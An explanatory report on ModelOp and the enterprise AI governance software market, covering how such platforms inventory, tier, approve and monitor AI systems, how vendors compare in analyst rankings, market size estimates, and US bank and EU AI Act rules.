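# ModelOp and the market for enterprise AI governance software

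## What does ModelOp sell, and how did its market form?

ModelOp is a Chicago software company that sells an AI governance platform, which is software that large organisations use to inventory their AI systems, assess the systems' risks, apply policies to them and keep evidence that they did so. The company has about 50 employees, according to its profile on the recruitment site Built In. Its typical customer is a large company in a regulated industry, and it names financial services, insurance, healthcare, manufacturing and government as its main sectors.

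Such companies have trouble knowing what AI they have. A bank may run credit-scoring models written by its own statisticians, chatbots rented from an AI company, and AI features added by an update to its office software. Different departments own these systems and often track them in separate spreadsheets. *The Industrialized AI Delivery Blueprint*, by ModelOp's chief executive, Dave Trier, cites a ModelOp survey in which 67% of enterprises reported between 101 and 250 proposed uses of AI, while 94% had fewer than 25 systems in production. Because the figures come from ModelOp, they are better evidence of the company's sales pitch than of the size of the problem.

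### One AI system, from proposal to retirement

In this invented example, a bank wants an AI agent for customer service. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools. Customers will ask about their accounts, and the agent will look up transactions and refund fees of up to $50. The bank pays an outside AI company for access to a large language model rather than training its own. It writes the instructions and connects the model to its systems. The functions described below follow two ModelOp product pages, *Enterprise AI Command Center* and *The AI System of Record*. Other vendors' platforms work in broadly the same order.

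The process starts with intake, when a manager in the customer-service department fills in a form covering the agent's purpose, the data it will use, the risks the manager foresees and the controls already in place. The software then sends the request to the teams that have to see it, such as security, privacy and legal.

The request also becomes an entry in the AI inventory, the bank's central register of AI systems and their owners, uses, components and risk levels. The entry names the manager as owner and lists the outside company's model and its exact version, the bank's written instructions, the two tools for looking up transactions and making refunds, and the filters that screen the agent's answers. According to Trier, ModelOp's software connects to the model registries of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It copies entries from them, so staff do not have to type all of this. The company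 also sells a discovery function that looks for AI tools nobody has registered.

Next, the bank assigns the agent a risk tier by applying rules its risk department wrote in advance to the answers on the form. The agent talks to customers, reads personal data and moves money, so it goes in the top tier. A tool that summarises internal meeting notes would go in the bottom tier and could pass with little or no human review. The method depends on honest and complete answers. If the manager forgets to mention refunds, the agent gets a lower tier and fewer people review it.

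The tier determines which tests and documents the bank requires. For this agent, testers might check whether it reports balances correctly, whether it treats similar customers alike, and whether a persistent customer can talk it into a $500 refund. ModelOp's software runs some tests itself. *Model Risk Industrialization* (2022), a ModelOp product sheet for banks, advertised ready-made tests of performance, stability and fairness, and the option for the bank's validators to add their own. The platform also gathers results from other testing tools and puts them into standard documents such as model cards, which briefly describe what a model is for and how well it performs.

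Each department then signs off on the agent in the same workflow, and the software holds the release until all required signatures are in. It records who approved the agent, when, and on what evidence.

All of this happens before the first customer uses the system. Runtime enforcement means blocking or changing what an AI system does while it runs. It usually takes place at an AI gateway, a checkpoint that calls to AI models and tools pass through so that rules can be applied to each call. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says the gateway intercepts each request before it reaches the model's provider and each response before it reaches the application. At the hypothetical bank, the gateway might remove account numbers from an outgoing message or reject a $500 refund that the agent attempts.

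Monitoring continues for as long as the agent runs. ModelOp's software tracks errors, bias, cost and drift, which is a gradual change in a system's inputs or results. If the agent begins to refund twice as many fees as in its first month, the software alerts the owner, who has to find out whether the cause is a fault, a new fee that annoys people, or customers who have learned what to type to get a refund. When the bank retires the agent, it cuts off the agent's access to the model and the bank's systems but keeps the entry, so that an auditor two years later can still see what the agent could do and who allowed it.

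### When the provider withdraws the model

The inventory entry is most useful when something changes outside the bank. Suppose the AI company announces that it will switch off the agent's model in 30 days. The bank can search its inventory for that model version and find every entry that lists it as a component, instead of writing to every department and hoping for complete replies.

The search might find the customer-service agent and a tool that drafts summaries of loan applications. A third use, complaint-sorting software that the bank buys from another firm, runs on the same model but is harder to find. The bank never calls the model directly, so the search finds this use only if somebody asked the firm what was inside its product and recorded the answer.

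Each entry then gives the bank the system's owner, its risk tier and the tests the system passed last time. For the agent, the team chooses a replacement model and reruns those tests, because a different model may follow the same instructions differently. The departments approve the new version, and the gateway sends the traffic to it. The loan tool is in a lower tier and needs fewer steps.

ModelOp's *A Visionary in AI Governance, Built for Industrialized AI Delivery* (2026) calls this list of components a "bill of materials", a term from manufacturing, and argues that most enterprises lack one. Its example is from June 2026, when two models from the AI company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became subject to export restrictions, and businesses learned that they can lose access to a leading model for reasons that have nothing to do with them. ModelOp does not name a customer that used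 its software to get through the episode.

### What ModelOp leaves to other companies

ModelOp's software keeps the records, runs the workflow and collects the evidence, but it does not carry the live traffic. In the same June post, ModelOp advises customers to get their gateway from an established security vendor, while ModelOp manages the policies that the gateway applies. In July 2026, ModelOp (2026) described one such partnership with Kong, a company that makes gateways. When the bank approves an AI tool in ModelOp, the software prompts Kong's gateway to open a route for it. If the bank withdraws approval, the gateway blocks access.

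ModelOp advertises the result as "mathematically guaranteed" security. That claim is too strong, because a gateway can stop only the calls that pass through it. An employee who pastes customer data into a chatbot on a private phone bypasses the gateway, and so does the complaint-sorting product that calls the model from its maker's own servers. An open route also shows only that somebody approved the agent, not that its answers are right.

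Even so, linking access to approval is an advance on a plain record, and it is recent. ServiceNow, a large vendor of workflow software with a rival product, told its customers that approval decisions in that product were informational before the March 2026 release, so a product owner could still select a server that nobody had approved. ServiceNow had shipped its own gateway only in December 2025, according to Snyder, who wrote the company's answers to customers' questions about it.

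### From Open Data Group to ModelOp

ModelOp grew out of Open Data Group, a consulting firm that Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, founded. Accounts differ on when the firm started. In an undated post that ModelOp still hosts, Grossman wrote that it began operations in 2002, built statistical models for clients and later turned towards software for running such models. The post also announced that two executives from the network company Infoblox were joining, Pete Foley as chief executive and Stu Bailey as chief technology officer. Grossman mentions 14 years of experience, which suggests that he wrote the post in about 2016.

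According to a press release by Open Data Group (2017), however, Foley and Bailey joined in 2014. ModelOp (2019) stated that the two men had founded the company "as ODG in 2016" and left Grossman out. Most likely, the 2016 date refers to the new management and the turn to products, and the consulting business was then about 14 years old.

The first product of the new period was FastScore, and governance was not yet its selling point. Data scientists then often wrote a model in a programming language that their IT department could not run, so engineers rewrote it by hand. FastScore let IT run models in whatever language they were written. JTonEDM's *First Look* (2017), an outside review, lists manual recoding among the problems the software addressed and describes a company moving from consulting to products.

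In October 2019 the company renamed itself ModelOp after the term ModelOps, which means managing every kind of model a company uses, from deployment to retirement. MLOps, for machine learning, was the better-known term, but ModelOp (2019) explained in a blog post that its customers had to deploy, monitor and govern many types of model. At about the same time, SAS, a much older analytics company, was selling a package called SAS ModelOps.

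Investors put a modest $16 million into ModelOp over two rounds, on top of an undisclosed amount from the founders and early backers. Gottsegen (2020), in *ModelOp Raises $6M to Help Enterprises Manage Their AI Models*, reported a Series A round led by Valley Capital Partners, with Silicon Valley Data Capital also taking part. At the time, ModelOp claimed five of the ten largest financial institutions as customers, without naming them. In 2024 the venture arm of Baird Capital led a $10 million Series B round and named three users: the fund manager Fidelity Investments, the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States. ModelOp's home page, *Industrialized AI delivery for the enterprise*, also shows the logos of Prudential and P&G.

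In February 2026, Trier, ModelOp's head of product for seven years, replaced Foley as chief executive, and Foley kept a seat on the board (ModelOp, 2026). Under Trier, the company sells "industrialized AI delivery", which includes governance, and promises to bring AI into production ten times faster. This offer is close to the 2017 pitch for FastScore.

### The bank rules behind the first buyers

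ModelOp's early customers were banks, which had a reason to buy that other companies lacked. Banks have used models for decades to price loans and estimate losses, and a bad model can cost a bank a lot of money. Validating, approving and monitoring these models is called model risk management. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out their expectations for it in a document known as SR 11-7.

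The central idea in the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The regulators wrote that such people need incentives, competence and influence. They divided validation into checking whether the model's design is sound, monitoring whether it still works as products, customers and markets change, and comparing its outputs with what happened. The same duties covered models a bank bought from a vendor. Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates.

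Most of the steps in the invented bank's workflow are already here. A bank with a few dozen models could manage them in spreadsheets, but a bank with many hundreds needed either more validators or software. ModelOp made this argument to risk departments in its 2022 product sheet. It said that trained validators were in short supply and promised to make them 30% more productive, but gave no basis for the number.

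The regulators replaced the document on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is a cover letter that cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is looser than the old text on almost every point relevant to governance software.

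| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates by means of theory | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules without such theory fall outside |
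| Review | Each model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model's purpose, method and rate of change |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built nor use the model | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one, including recently retired models | "Common industry practice" for models in development or in use |
| Force | Supervisory expectations | No enforceable standards; non-compliance alone brings no criticism from supervisors |
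| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The last row matters most for ModelOp's current business. Chatbots always fitted the 2011 definition poorly because it required a quantitative output and they produce text. In 2026 the regulators excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance in a footnote, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not the invented bank's customer-service agent.

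Banks are still answerable for such an agent. The same footnote says that their own risk management and governance practices should determine what controls it needs, and another says that supervisors may act on unsafe practices that result from poor model risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also said the agencies would issue a public request for information about banks' use of AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

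Examiners did not wait for it and by June had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

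The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order changed the government's vocabulary, and "super intelligence" now covers everything that officials used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out (OCC, 2026). The OCC suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By these criteria, the invented bank's $50 refunds matter more to the system's classification than the quality of its language model.

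Much of the framework reads like a description of a governance platform. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a complete inventory, approval at meaningful points in a system's life, monitoring, and limits on what each agent may do. The firm also stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. So no specific model-risk rule obliges a US bank to keep such records for generative AI, but the bank can expect an examiner to ask for them. ModelOp can sell to banks that worry about this, though a bank could also use a cheaper tool to answer the examiner.

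### Two other routes, and a name for the market

Other vendors arrived at the same product from different starting points. Start-ups such as Credo AI and Holistic AI, which date from around 2020, began with fairness and "responsible AI". They focused at first on harm to people, such as a hiring tool that rejects women more often than men, and their products were not only for banks. Another group of vendors already sold privacy software or governance, risk and compliance (GRC) software. GRC software tracks a company's policies, risks, controls and audits, and most of it is older than the AI governance market. OneTrust, which first became known for privacy software, had customers who already filled in assessments for every new use of personal data, so it could easily extend the process to every new use of AI. OneTrust (2026) now promotes enforcement at runtime as well, so the products have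 grown more alike.

Outside banking, two documents published in 2023 gave these vendors a common checklist. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide that divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets them. ModelOp's software lets customers link their controls to either document, as well as to SR 26-2 and the EU's AI Act.

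The research firm Gartner, which advises technology buyers and also sells services to vendors, then named and defined the category. In its market guide of 4 November 2025, Gartner called AI governance platforms an "emerging market", as quoted in a ModelOp press release (2025). The vendor Truyo dates Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for these platforms to 16 June 2026. The chart places vendors by "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Trustible (2026), another vendor, described it as the first such chart to treat AI governance platforms as a distinct market.

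In the report that accompanied the chart, Gartner also wrote that traditional model risk management and GRC methods are "no longer adequate for governing AI systems". ModelOp, a specialist vendor with an interest in that claim, quotes it with approval. Gartner's attention is good evidence that large companies now shop for this software as a separate category, but it doesn't reliably show how much they spend on it. According to Holistic AI, Gartner scored 13 vendors. They entered the market by all three routes, with ModelOp coming from bank models, Holistic AI from responsible AI and OneTrust from privacy.

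## How does ModelOp compare with its competitors?

Most of ModelOp's rivals now advertise the same functions. They differ more in what they started with, which usually determines which department they sell to and which part of their product they have worked on longest. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, sorts vendors by function in its *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* but acknowledges that many fit several categories.

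### Where the rivals came from

Credo AI and Trustible began with policy. Credo AI sells "policy packs", ready-made sets of requirements based on a law or standard such as the EU AI Act, so a customer's lawyers don't have to write their own. It names Mastercard and Cisco as customers. Trustible, based in Arlington, Virginia, sells to regulated enterprises.

Holistic AI began with testing and auditing. Monitaur started in 2019 and focused on insurers because they already understood risk and seemed likely to buy early, as the company explains in *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader*. ValidMind, which sells model risk management software to financial firms, is the closest to ModelOp's original business.

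The larger vendors added AI governance to products their customers already had. IBM combines it with GRC software in watsonx.governance, and Ashoori and Byrd (2026) argue in *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* that the two belong together. ServiceNow built on its workflow software, and OneTrust built on its privacy assessments. Iyer (2026) writes in *OneTrust Debuts as a Visionary in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* that OneTrust's product now recalculates a system's risk score when the system's data, model or use changes.

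| Vendor | Started from | Main buyers | Distinctive function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credo AI | Responsible AI and policy | Compliance and AI leaders at large companies | Policy packs for laws and standards |
| Trustible | Policy | Regulated enterprises | Matching AI uses to regulations |
| Holistic AI | Testing and auditing | Large companies | Finding unregistered AI and testing it |
| Monitaur | Assurance for high-stakes models | Insurers | Controls for high-risk systems, with expert support |
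| ValidMind | Model validation | Banks and other financial firms | Validation tests and their documentation |
| IBM watsonx.governance | A large software suite | Large enterprises | AI governance joined to GRC |
| ServiceNow | IT workflow software | IT departments | Approvals in a system that staff already use |
| OneTrust | Privacy software | Privacy and compliance teams | AI assessments alongside privacy assessments |
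| ModelOp | Running models for banks | Large regulated companies | One record and workflow for all types of model |

At the invented bank, the choice might depend on who holds the budget. A compliance office worried about European law would look at Credo AI first, while the model validators would start with ValidMind or ModelOp. An IT department that already runs on ServiceNow would ask why the bank needs another system.

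The vendors are hard to compare by revenue, the best guide to their relative size, because the start-ups are private and seldom disclose it, while IBM and ServiceNow sell governance as one product among many. ModelOp is small, and Gartner's *ModelOp Center* (2026), a page of customer reviews, lists only four ratings of its product since 2018, one of them from the past five years. All four are favourable, but reviewers complained about the amount of coding and the need for paid consultants to install the product. One customer had cut the time to put a model into production from as much as a year to weeks, but wrote that the initial set-up took longer than expected.

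According to the same page, customers pay for an annual licence whose price depends on how many models or AI systems they manage, and they run the software in their own data centre or cloud. ModelOp offers no shared online version that customers can sign up for. This suits a bank that wants to keep its records on its own network, but makes the product harder for a smaller company to try.

### Gartner's chart and its product scores

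Inclusion in Gartner's Magic Quadrant of June 2026 is itself a distinction, because Gartner assessed only 13 vendors. It identified more than 100 that market AI governance functions, according to a quotation in Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*.

Gartner rates IBM, Truyo and ServiceNow as Leaders, vendors that score highly on both ability to execute and completeness of vision. OneTrust describes the chart as placing IBM ahead of everyone on both axes. Holistic AI is the only Challenger, a vendor with strong execution but a less complete vision. ModelOp is one of five Visionaries, vendors with a more complete vision but weaker execution. In that group, OneTrust and Airia are slightly above ModelOp on execution, and Credo AI and Monitaur are below it. SAP, Relyance AI, Cranium AI and Saidot are Niche Players, vendors in the lower half on both axes. Trustible received an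 honourable mention, and ValidMind is not among the 13 vendors on the chart.

The accompanying report, Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), covers the same vendors but rates only their products. Gartner's analysts score each product on 13 capabilities, such as discovery, audit trails and ease of implementation. They then combine these scores for each of four use cases (agent governance, risk and compliance, security, and governance operations), weighting the capabilities differently for each.

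The weights can affect a product's overall score as much as the product itself does. Suppose a product scores 4.5 for workflow and 3.0 for usage reporting, and only those two capabilities count. Its overall score is 3.90 for a use case with weights of 60 to 40, and 3.45 for one with weights of 30 to 70.

ModelOp (2026) reported that it tied with IBM for the highest score in governing AI agents, 3.97 out of 5. Holistic AI reported 3.81 for the same use case and the highest score for risk and compliance, 3.90. It also led on discovery and registry, which covers finding and listing AI systems. ModelOp says it was the only vendor to score in the top three in all four use cases. That is a strong result for a company of about 50 people, but the 0.16-point gap between first and third place in governing AI agents is too small to choose a product by.

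ModelOp can tie with IBM on this score and still rank well below it on the chart because the two reports measure different things. Gartner's standard criteria for ability to execute cover the vendor's finances, sales, customer support and operations as well as the quality of its product. A bank that plans to keep its AI records in one system for ten years has good reason to ask whether the vendor will last that long and whether it has enough staff to help with the installation. IBM can reassure the bank on both points more easily than ModelOp can. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Truyo is also a Leader and is far smaller than IBM or ServiceNow.

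### Other analysts' rankings

Forrester, another research firm, ranked the market in August 2025, ten months before Gartner. Its Wave assessed ten vendors, according to Credo AI, and Spotlight's *Top Vendor Products for AI Governance Solutions in 2025* lists Credo AI and IBM as the two Leaders. Jana reports in *Credo AI Named a Leader in The Forrester Wave™* (2025) that Credo AI received full marks on 12 criteria. Credo AI also quotes Forrester's analyst as writing that large global enterprises had adopted its product more than any other. Monitaur (2025) announced that it was a Strong Performer, a grade below Leader, and a "Customer Favorite".

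Forrester did not include ModelOp among the ten. According to Spotlight, which summarises analysts' reports, ModelOp had widened its product from ModelOps to AI governance but fell short of Forrester's threshold for market presence and "mindshare", meaning how much Forrester's large clients think of a vendor. Forrester also left out OneTrust, partly because it considered the product incomplete.

Forrester does not seem to have published a newer ranking, since Credo AI was still advertising its 2025 placing at the top of its website in September 2026. In April 2026, Forrester published an overview, *The Responsible AI Solutions Landscape*, which includes ModelOp (ModelOp, 2026) among 30 vendors (Airia, 2026). Overviews of this kind describe vendors' size, products and customers without ranking them. When Forrester announced the overview, it warned buyers that vendors' messages were hard to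 decipher and that many different products were labelled "AI governance".

Chartis, a research firm that specialises in risk technology, also published a ranking in 2026. Several vendors received the grade of "category leader", including SAS and Solytics Partners (2026), so Monitaur's description of itself as "the overall category leader" does not necessarily mean that it came first. According to TechIntelPro's *SAS Named Category Leader in Chartis AI Governance Quadrant* (2026), Chartis evaluated 28 vendors. None of these announcements lists all 28, so it is unclear whether ModelOp was one of them.

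Of these vendors, IBM has the most consistent record. Gartner and Forrester both named it a Leader, as did a third research firm, IDC, in a 2025 assessment that IBM promotes. Forrester ranked Credo AI joint top, but ten months later Gartner placed it in the lower part of its Visionaries. Forrester excluded OneTrust, which Gartner then placed above ModelOp. Products may have changed between the two reports, but the firms also reward different things. According to Spotlight's summary, Forrester's Leaders have AI governance as a core mission and strong adoption by large companies, which describes Credo AI well.

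Analysts also disagree about which companies belong in the market. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst report from November, considers 46 vendors, including Microsoft, Amazon and several security companies, but not Truyo, one of Gartner's three Leaders.

Gartner and Forrester label ModelOp differently, but both assessments fit a small company whose product is stronger than its market position. Forrester found that ModelOp had too little market presence to be ranked, and Gartner rated its vision above its ability to execute.

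Outsiders can check little of the evidence behind these rankings. The full reports are behind paywalls, although readers can get Gartner's chart and the accompanying text by registering on IBM's page, *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026*. Gartner's free page for the product scores lists the vendors, capabilities and use cases but omits the scores themselves. The only public scores are therefore those that vendors chose to quote, and vendors have no reason to quote low ones.

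ModelOp's top score for agent governance is accurate, but the company has not always given its context. In June, ModelOp said that it shared the score with IBM. By October, in a press release that IT Business Net published as *ModelOp Takes Control of Enterprise AI Agent Sprawl* (2026), it described itself as "ranked highest" without mentioning IBM.

Analyst firms also sell services to the vendors they rank. Gartner says it produces its research "without input or influence from any third party", but on the same page it lists more than 23,000 vendor briefings as a source of its knowledge. This doesn't show that any vendor bought its place. Gartner itself tells readers to treat its findings as opinions, not statements of fact.

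### ModelOp's place above the other tools

ModelOp says its platform "operates above" a company's existing tools for AI development, data, security, IT service and GRC, and does not replace them. Version 3.5, which the company released on 22 October 2026, extends this approach to the systems Microsoft and Amazon sell for building and running agents.

Suppose a bank's refund agent runs on Amazon's system, and its personnel department has built a leave-booking agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Amazon's system shows the bank the refund agent, and Microsoft's shows it the leave-booking agent. ModelOp's software connects to both systems and compares the agents it finds with the bank's approved inventory. If nobody registered the leave-booking agent, the software creates an entry for it, assigns it a provisional risk tier, lists the controls that tier requires and sends it to the right people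 for approval.

The connections also carry data on cost. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. If the bank's monthly bill rises by $20,000, the invoice may show only which model was used more. ModelOp's software links the tokens to a particular use, so the bank can see that the refund agent caused most of the rise and ask whether the agent is worth the money. The company calls this "AI FinOps", after an existing practice for controlling the cost of cloud computing.

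Cost tracking is part of a wider change in what ModelOp claims to sell. On 2 June 2026, ModelOp (2026) launched its AI Delivery Engine, or MADE, which lets customers and their consultants connect their own AI agents to the approval and release process. The company says this cuts delivery from months to days but cites no measurements. Trier argues that there are three obstacles to using AI widely: governance, keeping up when outside models change, and enforcing rules wherever AI runs. He also says software built around helpdesk tickets was never meant to trace each use of AI to the models beneath it, a criticism that fits ServiceNow better than any other rival.

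This strategy makes good commercial sense. Large companies buy AI from several suppliers, and each supplier has most reason to manage its own products well. Delivery and cost control also appeal to executives who want more AI, whereas the buyers of governance alone are often the departments that slow AI adoption. Gartner's 13 capabilities include "AI value tracking" and "AI usage reporting", so these features still fall within the governance market. ModelOp has also signed up partners to reach more customers without a large sales force. One of them, Carahsoft, gives it access to public-sector contracts.

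Monitaur, by contrast, holds that governance must be independent of the technology it oversees, and it regards software for deploying and running models as infrastructure. ModelOp can reply that its product sits above the systems that run the models. But the more ModelOp promises to speed up delivery, the more its customers will judge it by how many projects pass review, so a reviewer who stops a project makes the product look worse.

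### What the large vendors could absorb

Microsoft and IBM are building some of the same functions. In August 2026, Microsoft outlined a design that connects written policies to runtime enforcement, continuous testing and audit evidence, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026). IBM's plans are closer to ModelOp's product. Ashoori and Byrd mention a "Governance Graph", which will bring together a company's AI inventory and record how its parts depend on one another, much like ModelOp's bill of materials. They also mention agents that will help to register new uses of AI, which overlap with MADE.

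IBM also describes watsonx.governance as independent of any one platform, so ModelOp is not the only company offering to oversee AI across platforms. Gartner expects 75% of AI platforms to include governance functions by 2027, according to a forecast reproduced by Credo AI. ModelOp can lose a sale to a weaker built-in function if that function is good enough for a customer who has already paid for it.

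ModelOp competes best for customers that run their models and agents on a variety of systems. The hypothetical bank would have little reason to buy a separate governance layer if it ran everything on Microsoft's systems, but much more reason if it also used Amazon's systems and its own servers, and had a few hundred older statistical models. However, ModelOp depends on connections to systems that Microsoft and Amazon own, and either company could make those connections less useful if it wanted to sell the same overview itself.

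Frontier distinguishes products that list AI across a whole company but can stop only some of it from products that reliably block an agent's action but can't identify which business rule it breaks. ModelOp is stronger at listing AI across a company and relies on partners for much of the blocking. Frontier also found that GRC software, gateways, security tools and workflow products are converging, so these partners may expand into other parts of the market. Kong, ModelOp's gateway partner, is on Frontier's list of 46 vendors.

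In April 2025, Credo AI agreed to let its rival IBM sell its policy packs as an add-on to watsonx.governance, under the name "Compliance Accelerators". IBM gets regulatory content without having to write it, and Credo AI reaches IBM's customers. Credo AI hopes that some of them will buy its full platform, but they may instead decide that the packs are all they need. The deal makes the two products harder for buyers to compare, because IBM's regulatory content may be Credo AI's.

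## How large is the market, and who is likely to win it?

Estimates of what organisations will spend on AI governance software in 2026 range from $275 million to about $5.5 billion. Gartner (2026) published the low figure in August. Six months earlier, its *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had estimated $492 million for the same year.

The high figure is based on Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, which forecasts $15.8 billion for 2030 but gives no number for 2026. At 30% growth, dividing that forecast by 1.3 for each earlier year gives about $5.5 billion for 2026 and $3.3 billion for 2024. Two firms that sell market reports give estimates in between, in MarketsandMarkets' *AI Governance Market* (2025) and Grand View Research's *AI Governance Market Size, Share & Trend Analysis Report*. For both,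 the last column of the table applies the firm's growth rate to its starting figure.

| Publisher | Date | What it counts | Starting figure | Forecast | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | August 2026 | AI governance platforms, as one segment of "securing AI" | $275m (2026) | $462m in 2027 | $275m |
| Grand View Research | Undated | "Solutions" and services | $308.3m (2025) | $3.59bn in 2033, at 36% a year | About $420m |
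| Gartner | February 2026 | AI governance platforms | $492m (2026) | Over $1bn in 2030 | $492m |
| MarketsandMarkets | January 2025 | Platforms, MLOps, privacy and data tools, consulting | $890.6m (2024) | $5.78bn in 2029, at 45.3% a year | About $1.9bn |
| Forrester | Undated | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | About $3.3bn (2024, implied) | $15.8bn in 2030, at 30% a year | About $5.5bn |

### What each firm counts

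Most of the gap between Gartner's and Forrester's figures probably comes from definitions. Gartner's August figure covers only dedicated platforms, about a tenth of a $2.8 billion market that it calls "securing AI". The rest is AI gateways ($251 million), software that controls how employees use AI ($433 million), protection for AI applications ($508 million) and an "other" category of almost $1.4 billion that Gartner doesn't break down. Even the whole $2.8 billion is only half of Forrester's figure. Forrester expects tools for models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge with AI governance, which suggests that its figure already includes some of them, but its public summary doesn't list them.

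OneTrust shows why the market is hard to measure. According to Secure Privacy, a competitor, OneTrust has more than 1,200 customers that each pay it over $100,000 a year, or at least $120 million in total. Much of that money must be for privacy software. Counting all of it as AI governance revenue would add more than 40% to Gartner's August total.

MarketsandMarkets defines AI governance most broadly. It estimates that investors put $13 billion into the field between 2019 and 2023, including $6.9 billion in MLOps, the tools for building and running machine-learning models. A definition limited to inventories and approvals would exclude most of this investment.

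Outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining gap is real disagreement, because the firms' free summaries don't explain details such as how much of IBM's revenue they count. The estimates from the two market-research houses, Grand View Research and MarketsandMarkets, are especially weak evidence. Grand View profiles eleven companies, including the industrial groups ABB and Siemens, but only two of them, IBM and SAP, are among the 13 on Gartner's chart. It also gets the name of Tata Consultancy Services wrong. MarketsandMarkets says its "historical data" covers 2024 to 2029. Grand View's estimate falls between Gartner's two but doesn't confirm either.

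The vendor Credo AI credits Gartner with a forecast of $309 million for 2025 and nearly $4.8 billion for 2034. Neither of Gartner's two announcements contains those figures. The 2025 figure and the growth rate almost match Grand View's, so Credo AI may have attributed another firm's forecast to Gartner.

Gartner's estimate for 2026 fell by 44% between February and August. Gartner has not explained the drop, and the August announcement doesn't mention the February figure. The two estimates come from different lines of research. Lauren Kornutick discussed the first in an interview about regulation, and Shailendra Upadhyay presented the second as part of a security forecast. In February, Gartner described governance platforms as enforcing policies at runtime, but in August it counted gateways separately. Adding gateways back gives $526 million, which is close to the February figure, though this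 may be a coincidence. Gartner's growth forecasts also differ. Its February figures implied roughly 19% a year to reach $1 billion by 2030, while in August it expected 68% in 2027 alone.

The most reasonable estimate of the market for dedicated platforms is a few hundred million dollars, which is small for so many vendors. If the more than 100 vendors that Gartner identified shared $275 million equally, each would get less than $3 million a year. For a company of ModelOp's size, that is about $55,000 per employee, too little to pay software engineers in Chicago. If they shared Forrester's $5.5 billion equally instead, each would get about $55 million.

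### What the law requires, and when

Every firm in the table cites regulation as a reason to buy, and Gartner's February forecast relies on it most. Gartner expects AI rules to reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and to cause $1 billion in compliance spending, and it projects that governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%. If the 20% applies to that $1 billion, customers would save $200 million with software that costs them more than $1 billion, so they would need other reasons to buy it.

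The EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, began to apply generally on 2 August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed the Act's most demanding part. The dates below come from *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, and from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

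| Applies from | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking AI-generated content from systems that were on the market before August; new bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement |
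| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices |

According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, the transparency duties cover companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. If the hypothetical bank had customers in the EU, its refund agent might already have to identify itself as a machine. The bank could wait until December 2027 to make its loan-scoring model comply, because credit assessment is among the postponed uses listed by Mondaq, a site for legal articles.

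The postponement matters to vendors because the high-risk rules require work that their software organises, including risk management, quality management and technical documentation. A company does not need a new platform to display a notice that says "you are talking to an AI system". The EU also softened its rule on AI literacy, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

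The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, but older laws still cover decisions that companies make with AI. A lender must give a rejected applicant its reasons, and an employer may not discriminate in hiring, whatever software it uses. States and cities have added narrower rules. New York City began enforcing yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools in 2023, and an Illinois law requiring employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions took effect in January 2026. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it the following year. Banks also answer to examiners, although SR 26-2 itself excludes generative AI.

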